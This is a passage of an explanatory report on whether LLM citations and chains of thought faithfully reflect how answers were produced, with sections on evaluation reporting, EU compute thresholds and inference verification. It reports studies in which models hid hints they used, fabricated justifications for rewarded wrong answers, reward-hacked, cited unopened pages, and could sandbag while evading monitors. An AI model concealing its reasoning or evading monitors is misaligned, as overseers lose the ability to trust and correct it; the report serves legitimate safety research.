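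But that is too strong as a general claim. A third program that always answered from memory would output "Berlin" in the second row, so editing the document would expose it. Abbas and colleagues detect this kind of program without looking inside the model. This difference also matters most to someone relying on a medical guideline, because Programs A and B would both follow a revision and the third program would not. Researchers can therefore test whether an answer would change with its source, but when two sources agree, they cannot tell from outputs which one produced the answer.

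#### Can internal signals settle it?

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to use a model's internal activity to predict whether a name came from memory or from the context. They built examples in which only one source was available, by removing the name from the passage if the model could recall it unaided and leaving it in otherwise. The classifiers scored up to 0.96 out of 1 on new examples of this kind.

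When both sources were available, a classifier attributed 87.1 per cent of answers to the context. Nobody can check this figure, because the right labels in these cases are unknown. It could mean that models usually take the answer from the context when they can. But the classifier might partly be detecting the presence of the name instead of its use, because in training the name was always in the passage for one class and never for the other. A further test by Brink and colleagues supports this concern. They asked questions that the model could answer from memory and supplied unrelated passages that happened to contain the answer, and the best classifier's score fell to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance.

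Abbas and colleagues ran into a similar problem with output probabilities. Their best signal compared the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages. This showed what the model already knew, but not what it used to answer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, but when given the edited passages, it followed them for 191 of those values.

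Their figures do suggest a quick first check, asking the question again without documents. In the edited test, 13.2 per cent of the model's answers came from memory when it could produce the value unaided, compared with 2.9 per cent when it could not. A citation is therefore better evidence that an answer came from its source when the fact is recent or obscure than when it is famous.

Outsiders can run only some of these tests on commercial models. Planting and editing require control over the documents, which customers have when they supply the documents but not when an agent searches the live web. Patching requires access to the model's internal activity. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that models offered only through an online interface typically do not provide the probabilities needed for precise removal tests. The companies that run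 the models could perform all of these tests.

### Which remedies would help?

**Exact quotation.** In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026), models had to follow each claim with a document number and a word-for-word quotation. Simply asking for this worked badly. On one set of questions, Qwen3-8B scored 12.8 out of 100 for finding the right passage. The score rose to 55.1 when software let the model write only words found in the document, and to 61.9 when the model wrote freely and software then replaced each near-quotation with the closest real passage. About 40 per cent of attempts on that set still failed after three retries, and scores on biomedical questions were much lower.

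A quotation makes citation support easier to check, since the reader doesn't have to search a whole page. But it cannot establish faithfulness, because the model writes the claim before the quotation. In the highest-scoring version, software may even choose the final quotation. If the quotation came first, it would be in the context when the model wrote the claim, but the model could still have selected one that agreed with what it remembered.

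The harness can keep a provenance record by logging every page it fetches and every passage it gives to the model. Faizan and Alharthi propose adding the list of citations, an estimate of each document's influence, and the conditions under which that influence was measured. Cryptographic signatures could also prove that nobody had altered the documents.

It is easier to disprove a citation with such a log than to confirm one. If the model never received any text from a page, it cannot have used that page in the answer. This check would be useful for deep research agents. In the SmoothScore tests, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2 per cent of the pages it cited, and a log would show that it had seen only a search snippet for the rest. But a page that did reach the model may have had no effect on the answer, and the answer may depend on pages the model did not cite.

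Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model should cite "model memory" when it answers from its weights. That label would need to be verified, and current detectors are too weak to do so. If a missed case is c times as harmful as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when the share of flags that are correct exceeds 1/(1 + c). If the two are equally harmful, more than half the flags must be correct, and the best detector that Abbas and colleagues tested reached 45 per cent. If a missed case is three times as harmful, the threshold drops to 25 per cent, and flagging then reduced the total harm for some models.

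**Rewards for attribution.** Khan and Bhuyan propose running the planting test during training and penalising a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. The test takes little compute and requires no judge model. Used alone, however, the penalty would be easy to exploit, because a model that always cited the first passage would never switch to a planted one and so would never be penalised. Developers would have to combine the penalty with a reward for citing passages that support the answer.

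Another method, SelfCite, rewards a citation if the model is less likely to generate the statement when the cited text is removed, and if it is still likely to generate the statement when given only that text. When the model is likely to generate the statement even without the sources, the first condition gives a good citation almost no reward, and the second can reward a poor one.

A developer could instead reward the model for following edited facts, which targets dependence on the source most directly. But the same training would teach it to repeat whatever a document contains, including false claims such as a 1967 date for the iPhone. In the deep research tests, a single planted false document already led more than half of the reports to a false conclusion. A model should be able to disagree openly with a source. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model sometimes did this by reporting the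 altered date with a warning.

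## Is the written reasoning a true record?

A reasoning model's chain of thought looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and many researchers treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about 24 per cent of recent papers that used chains of thought (244 of 1,000) also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 38 per cent (16 of 42).

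Suppose a doctor asks a model for a diagnosis, and the model writes two pages about the patient's blood tests before naming a thyroid disease. The pages could be a good or bad record in three separate respects:

- validity: each step follows from the facts and the steps before it
- dependence: the model needed these steps to reach its diagnosis
- disclosure: the steps mention whatever had an important influence on the diagnosis

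The doctor can check validity by working through the text. That is enough for a mathematical proof, because a valid proof establishes its conclusion however the model found it. A diagnosis, however, involves weighing conflicting evidence. If the patient's sex decided the model's choice and the text never mentions it, the doctor could approve every step and still not know why the model preferred this diagnosis to another. Testing dependence or disclosure requires changing the input or the reasoning and running the model again.

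### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Anthropic tested disclosure in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Some hints claimed that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and some put the answer in invented metadata. Others told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer and could decide whether to use it. When a model had used a hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. The percentages that did were:

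| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of hint | 25 | 39 |
| Unauthorised access and similar hints | 41 | 19 |

The chains that left out the hints were substantially longer on average, so the models were not omitting them to save space. The models also tended to disclose the hints less often on harder questions. Using a different model to judge the chains can give quite different disclosure rates, especially for R1.

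Anthropic expected models to disclose more if they had to rely on their reasoning. It therefore trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding correct results. Disclosure at first rose by 63 per cent of its starting level on one test and 41 per cent on another. It then levelled off, and much more training did not raise it above 28 per cent on the first test or 20 per cent on the second.

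In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do this in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. Instead, they often invented an argument for the wrong answer. For example, a model given a hint that fish increases cancer risk might argue at length for choosing fish over obesity.

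Anthropic noted that its questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning. A model that can answer directly has little need to write down what influenced its answer, so the results may not apply to harder tasks.

### Altering the reasoning midway

If an answer depends on the reasoning before it, damaging the reasoning should affect the answer. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested this with nine open-weight models on 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic that all the models had solved. They stopped each chain of thought at five points, from 10 to 90 per cent of the way through, and altered it in one of seven ways:

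- harmless changes: adding a correct step from another model, or rewording the whole chain so far
- noise: inserting random characters, or replacing a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia
- misleading changes: adding a wrong step, inserting a false mathematical fact, or replacing a step with the start of a chain on an unrelated topic

The same model then continued from the altered text eight times. It counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. The models nearly always passed this test, but early alterations did more harm, and the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) recovered least often.

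If a model still gets the right answer after a step in its reasoning is damaged, that is evidence that the answer did not depend on that step. The answer may even have been settled before the model started writing. But the models usually recovered by writing more. When a paragraph about slavery appeared in the middle of a number puzzle, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and went back to the puzzle. Inserted Wikipedia text made the chains of reasoning 53 to 665 per cent longer, depending on the model. The models would not need these repairs if their answers did not depend on the written reasoning, so recovery also suggests that the answer depended on the new steps. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to make the model answer immediately after the alteration, before it could repair anything.

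The experiment is also limited because every alteration except the rewording changed only the latest step. A model interrupted 90 per cent of the way through may already have written the answer in an earlier, unaltered step.

Rewording lowered accuracy most consistently, even though it kept the meaning. Normally, about 15 per cent of the sentences in a chain express doubt. After a rewording, only about 8 per cent of the sentences in the model's own continuation did, and most models stopped sooner. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" therefore seem to help the model find its errors. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after the start of an unrelated chain raised the share of problems on which models were robust by 7 to 21 percentage points. After other alterations, adding it raised the share by at most about 3 points.

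von Recum and colleagues also had one model finish another's altered chain from the 30 per cent mark. QwQ-32B, a strong model, was robust on 97.1 per cent of problems when it took over from the smallest model. The smallest model was robust on only 67.1 per cent when it took over from QwQ-32B, barely more than the 65.3 per cent it managed with its own chains. The opening third of a good solution did little for a model that could not complete the rest.

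How many of its written reasoning steps a model needs varies with its training and the task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested individual steps in 16 models. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18 per cent of steps were necessary to the answer when the models classified film reviews or solved school mathematics problems. For OpenAI's o4-mini, trained with reinforcement learning to reason, the figure was 74 to 88 per cent on five of six tasks but 24 per cent on medical questions. A low figure is not a fault in itself, because a model may recognise a hostile review immediately, but the reader then learns little from the explanation about how the model reached its verdict.

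### When the model needs to write things down

The case for trusting chains of thought is stronger on tasks too hard for a single forward pass, because the model then needs its written intermediate results, so the text should contain real information. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tests this argument with harder versions of the hints.

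METR gave models mathematics questions that the models had failed in ten out of ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The questions were not multiple choice, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. Some clues were themselves puzzles. In one, an email contained a riddle about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and a reply revealed that the target answer was 4 more than the riddle's solution, so the model had to work out that 3 + 8 + 4 = 15.

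METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning. The reasoning plausibly left out both the working and any mention of the clue in only three of them. This standard was lenient, because a model could give a false source for its numbers and still pass if it wrote out the calculation. Models did not reliably meet a stricter standard that required the reasoning to acknowledge using the clue, even when the clues were complex, so a reader could not always tell where the numbers came from.

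METR used another model, OpenAI's o3, to detect clue use from the question, the chain and the answer, without showing it the clue. It caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those that did not. Its warnings would be less reliable if clue use were rare. If one run in 100 used a clue, only about 21 per cent of the warnings would be correct. METR had to write a special prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85 per cent of the time.

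#### Influences that need no working out

Something can influence a model's answer without requiring any calculation of its own. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues looked for such influences in medical diagnosis in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). They gave the model Qwen3-8B patient records with 22 details each and asked which of ten thyroid conditions each patient had. Their main analysis included only cases where the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning, so it could not have known the answer first and justified it afterwards.

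They then deleted one detail from the record and compared the model's accuracy over 1,000 chains of thought:

minimum share of right answers influenced = (accuracy with the detail − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the detail

If accuracy falls from 50 to 40 per cent when the record omits the patient's sex, for example, then sex influenced at least 20 per cent of the right answers. In the experiment, the average minimum was 19 per cent for sex and 24 per cent for a field labelled "query on thyroxine". The chains almost never used either detail in their reasoning. (Merely repeating the patient's sex at the start did not count as using it.)

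These details might have affected only the model's final answer, and not the reasoning before it. To check, the researchers took chains written when the record lacked a detail, kept the reasoning fixed, and added the detail to the record at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7 per cent of the full effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence had worked through the reasoning without appearing in it.

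These results are consistent with METR's. A model has to decode a difficult clue in several steps, which appear in the text, but a patient's sex can slightly change many judgements without needing a step of its own. The argument from difficulty therefore supports checking a chain of thought for calculations and elaborate plans, but it gives little assurance that bias will appear there. Bürger and colleagues expect an influence to become visible if the model has to spend enough consecutive steps on it. Their largest model had 31 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

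#### Newer models

The argument from difficulty also applies to fewer tasks as models improve. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models which predict text better after pretraining can also reason better without writing. Some architectural changes have the same effect. A newer model might need only a single forward pass for a clue that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to work out in writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also give a model more control over what its chain of thought contains.

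OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Most of the evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors. In such tests, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid coded reasoning in ordinary text.

Companies report different trends in how much control their models have over their chains of thought. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed the companies' published tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control than an earlier Mythos model, while Google DeepMind found no increase from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon after allowing for the length of the chains. A model with such control could hide its reasoning, but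 will not necessarily do so.

### Do search agents reason from what they find?

A search agent's chain of thought gives a reader more to check, because queries and retrieved passages interrupt the reasoning. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, compared these parts in agents trained with rewards for correct answers. They measured how often a search followed from the reasoning before it, how often the next piece of reasoning made proper use of the retrieved text, and how often the final answer appeared in the last piece of reasoning. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the percentages were:

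| Agent | Correct answers | Search follows from reasoning | Reasoning uses results | Answer appears in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 43.6 | 82.7 | 23.6 | 12.2 |
| ReSearch | 40.6 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 |
| DeSA-7B | 42.4 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 48.5 |

The agents were about equally accurate, so their accuracy scores did not reveal these differences. The version of Search-R1 trained with an extra reward for output format often moved straight to the next query without discussing what it had found. It tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer.

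Zhou and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with a method called VERITAS, which adds a small reward when the reasoning makes proper use of the retrieved text. A correct answer still counts for 20 times as much. Across seven sets of questions, the average share of reasoning that used the retrieved text, as measured by a smaller judge model, rose from 60.8 to 69.7 per cent, and correct answers rose from 43.1 to 44.7 per cent. When the team applied the reward from the start of training instead of phasing it in later, the share reached 76.6 per cent, but only 43.3 per cent of answers were correct. The team attributes this to reward hacking.

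All three measures compare one piece of text with another, so they test whether the record is coherent. An agent that already knew the answer could summarise a passage accurately, state the answer and get full marks, just as it could attach a suitable citation afterwards. To show that VERITAS makes answers depend more on the passages, researchers would need to test it with edited passages.

### Reasoning that outsiders cannot read

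For their newest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally show users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought. Davies and Bearman say companies keep the raw reasoning private because competitors could use it to train their own models and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

A summary makes disclosure harder to measure, because an omission may come from the model or from the summariser. Suppose a model mentions a hint in 40 per cent of its chains and the summaries keep three-quarters of those mentions. An outsider would find a rate of 30 per cent and could not tell how many mentions the summaries had left out. A summary may also omit the doubts and mistakes that would show where the model had difficulty. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments of von Recum and colleagues on a model that shows only summaries, because they would need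 to alter its raw reasoning and have the model continue from the altered text.

Even the raw text can be hard to follow. When OpenAI published extracts from misbehaving agents' reasoning, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside them, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

A few outside evaluators get more access. METR, for example, has read raw chains of thought from several companies' internal models under agreed terms. Everyone else depends largely on the companies' own tests. Davies and Bearman found that no leading company publishes tests for all the main ways reasoning can mislead: justifying an answer the model had already chosen, writing text that does not reflect the computation behind it, and hiding information in the choice of words. Anthropic's published scores show that unfaithful reasoning persists but is becoming less common in its more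 powerful models. OpenAI measures faithfulness differently, and Google's safety reports do not cover it systematically, so outsiders cannot use these figures to rank the three companies' models.

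## What changes for testing and regulation?

Companies usually publish a score beside a model's name, as if it described the weights alone. Hariri and colleagues collected 80 answers from one open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, to each of 120 competition mathematics problems. They could turn the same saved answers into very different scores:

| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of single answers | 75.6% |
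| Most common of the 80 answers | 78.3% |
| Answer with the highest average token log-probability | 65.8% |
| At least one of the 80 correct | 91.7% |
| All 80 correct | 43.3% |

A score therefore describes a model together with its effort setting, sampling rule, tools, harness and budget. Even the length limit can matter. On a newer set of problems, gpt-oss-20b reached the 81,920-token limit in 16 per cent of its high-effort answers and none of its low-effort ones, so a longer limit could have changed only the high-effort score.

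### What evaluators should disclose

In the framework they published in August 2026, Hariri and colleagues treat the whole system as the thing under test. They want evaluators to disclose:

- the model, the prompt and any reasoning controls
- how the software samples tokens, and how many attempts it makes
- how it selects an answer, including what it does with ties and what it submits if no answer is valid
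- what makes it stop
- the total computation, including discarded attempts and calls to a judge
- the uncertainty of the result, and which sources of variation that covers

Even the details that look trivial can change a result. In the SELF-POT study, a fallback rule alone turned the judge's loss in programming into a gain.

Under the framework, evaluators should also compare selection rules by applying them to the same saved answers. When they compare complete systems, they should let each system generate its own answers and count all the resources it uses. Only a comparison of complete systems can show that stopping early reduces token use, because discarding a finished answer does not recover the tokens used to generate it.

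When a system attempts each question k times, Hariri and colleagues recommend reporting the share of questions it answers correctly at least once, at least twice, and so on up to all k times. The first figure is coverage, the last is all-k success, and the average of all k figures is the single-attempt accuracy. For example, a system that solves 80 per cent of questions at least once in two attempts and 40 per cent both times has a single-attempt accuracy of 60 per cent.

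#### The released attempts

The team released 1,403,520 attempts, which other researchers can use to test new selection rules without paying to generate answers. Of these, 192,000 come from 20 model configurations on the 120 mathematics problems. With 80 attempts per problem instead of one, the median configuration's coverage rose from 56.5 to 82.1 per cent, but the median share of problems solved all 80 times was 15.0 per cent.

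Another 59,520 attempts come from two models on 186 newer competition problems. Here a model scored each answer without seeing the correct one, and the software submitted the answer with the highest score. The results, in per cent, were:

| | At least one of 80 correct | Submitted answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 72.6 | 58.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.9 | 75.8 |
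| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 93.5 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 94.6 | 86.6 |

Going from medium to high effort raised coverage by less than 2 points but raised the accuracy of submitted answers by about 6 points. An evaluator who reported only coverage would have missed most of the benefit.

The remaining 1,152,000 attempts are on 3,600 graduate-level questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b averaged 45.0 per cent, with coverage of 81.9 per cent. High coverage is easy to reach here because the questions are multiple-choice, typically with about ten options, and 80 random guesses would almost always include the right one. The model nevertheless got 650 questions wrong in all 80 attempts. It kept making the same kinds of mistake on those questions, and no way of choosing among its answers could have helped.

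### Safety tests on a small budget

A safety evaluator may want to know whether a model can write a working attack on a piece of software. If the model succeeds in 0.5 per cent of attempts, an evaluator who makes ten attempts has a 95 per cent chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts, and can tell when one works, has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success.

A run of failed attacks gives limited reassurance. If n independent attempts all fail, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below about 3/n. To show that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, the evaluator must show that the success rate per attempt is below 0.005 per cent, which takes about 60,000 failures in a row.

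No comparable formula exists for longer reasoning. Tillman argues that compute extrapolation, in which a model keeps improving as it uses more computation per task than it did in training, makes it much harder to test for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model scores 10 per cent with 100,000 tokens per task and 20 per cent with a million, the most it used in training. If every further tenfold increase adds ten points, it will score 40 per cent with 100 million tokens. If it gains half as much beyond a million tokens, it will score 30 per cent, and if it gains nothing, it will stay at 20. Tests of up to a million tokens would give the same results in all three cases.

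To choose between them, the evaluator must know the model's training budget per task, which companies do not publish, and run at least some tests beyond it. Results from older models are a poor substitute, because Tillman expects both the size of the gains and the point at which they stop to increase. The tasks must also allow improvement to show in the scores. If a model fails every task at every budget the evaluator can test, the scores are all zero and show no trend. Partial credit or easier versions of the tasks can help. Reporting that a model failed 100 attempts of a million tokens each is more informative than reporting that it lacks the ability.

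### Rules based on training compute

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to decide which general-purpose models need the closest supervision. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, and classifies it as posing systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A provider can argue that its model should not be classified this way, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact.

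Training the 70-billion-parameter model from the opening example would take 63 per cent of the threshold. The model stays below the threshold whether it generates 500 tokens per question or 500 million.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding, tell providers in an annex to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities before deployment. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, but the computation used to generate 100 answers for a customer and return the best one does not. Providers can also leave out the computation used for evaluations and for training a larger model whose outputs they use to train a smaller one. Their estimates need only be accurate to within 30 per cent, so a provider could correctly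 report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model slightly above the threshold.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

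The Act requires the European Commission to adjust the threshold as technology changes, and the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists it as under review. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to a change. A higher threshold would reduce paperwork but would also exempt more models that users can strengthen by running them for longer. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service, has published studies of other criteria, including a model's capabilities and how many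 people it reaches.

Europe also has no official standard for how much computation a test should allow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that outside evaluators may use inconsistent methods at first, and that the AI Office may develop a common approach.

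President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same threshold. The total includes computation for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computation used to answer customers.

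#### Does longer thinking defeat the threshold?

Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a rapid increase in the computation used to run models could undermine rules that focus on training, because a developer could improve a model's performance without training it further. An earlier version said this would "derail" the approach. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* also criticises such rules.

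*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested the argument on published benchmark results. At any given number of tokens, models with more training compute scored higher. In every period studied, additional tokens brought diminishing returns and scores eventually levelled off, though this generally happened at higher token counts for newer models. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million.

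Ruiloba Portilla describes that gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,300, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. The figures are also in tokens, not FLOP. A model with less training is often smaller and uses less compute per token. If it were a third of the size, it would need less than five times as much compute to reach the same score. Replacing training with longer answers may therefore take considerably less compute on this test than the summary suggests.

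The comparison also mixes models of different ages from different developers. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison because they came out on the same day and the larger had nine times as much training compute. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

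Whether a training-compute threshold still works, given these results, depends on its purpose. The EU wants to identify models that match the most advanced ones, and training compute still helps to rank models that get the same number of tokens. A rule meant to keep every model below a fixed level of danger is more likely to fail, because a model under the limit can make up for a tenfold difference in training compute, at least on some tasks. Ruiloba Portilla did this work in a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute that proposes a rule of this second kind, a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

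Another reply is that running heavy computation for many answers requires many chips, which are harder to hide than software. In its largest runs, the search system Argus used about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per question. An Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed, the rate the Commission assumes in its examples, would take about five minutes per question. A service answering a million such questions a day would need about 3,500 chips, and probably more, because chips often run less efficiently when generating text. Someone with a single dangerous question would need one chip for about five minutes. Limits on chips can therefore restrict mass use but do little to prevent a few harmful uses.

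Ord's other concern is that a developer could let a model think for a long time, train its successor on the results and repeat the process. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence of such a loop but thinks the conditions for it exist, because models are getting smaller relative to their training data and cheaper to run. The cost of achieving a fixed score on one set of benchmarks fell 73-fold a year by the median estimate, although other ways of averaging the same data give figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. The EU's counting rules partly cover such a loop, since they include the computation used to generate private training data.

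### Paying for reasoning that nobody can see

Customers face a version of the regulator's problem, because they pay for computation they cannot observe. Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, a service whose value the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. After a car repair, for example, the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed all the new parts. A customer who gets a correct answer at high effort likewise cannot tell whether low effort would have failed. The customer could run the task again at low effort to find out, but that would usually cost more than it saved.

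On the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average bill at extra-high effort was $1.24, with $0.60 for input and $0.64 for visible output and hidden reasoning. A customer who runs the harness can count the input and visible output tokens, but has only the provider's count for the reasoning. Two runs of the same task can use very different amounts of reasoning, so a count that was 20 per cent too high would not look unusual. This is why Sun and colleagues want reasoning charges to be verifiable, though it does not mean that any provider overcharges.

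### Checking that the computation ran

A provider could also save money by quietly substituting a smaller or compressed model for the one a customer chose. There are four main ways to check for this:

- **Comparing outputs.** A tester sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of answers differ statistically. This needs no help from the provider, but it works only if a trusted copy exists, as with open-weight models.
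- **Repeating part of the work.** The provider stores the text of each run with a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity. An auditor who has the weights recomputes a random sample. This is faster than the original run, because the auditor's copy can read the finished text in parallel.
- **Secure hardware.** A chip signs a statement identifying the software and weights it has loaded. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.
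- **Cryptographic proof.** The provider proves mathematically that particular weights produced an output, without revealing them. Such proofs have taken far more computation than the runs they verify, which is a serious obstacle for long reasoning.

An auditor who repeats a run cannot insist on an exact match. Hariri and colleagues point out that differences in numerical precision, or in how a server groups its requests, can change the choice between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, and the rest of the reasoning may then diverge. Allowing for small differences might let a lightly compressed model pass the audit.

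These methods could let an auditor confirm the number of hidden tokens without the tokens being made public. They can't show that the tokens were useful, because the count would be just as accurate if the model had rambled.

These proofs also don't verify grounding. A valid proof shows that specific weights produced a specific output from a specific input. The proof is still valid if the input contained a false web page, or if the model answered from memory and cited a page it had not used. To find out whether an answer depended on a page, someone still has to change the page and run the model again. Verification would make that experiment more trustworthy when an outsider runs it, by confirming that the provider used the same model both times.
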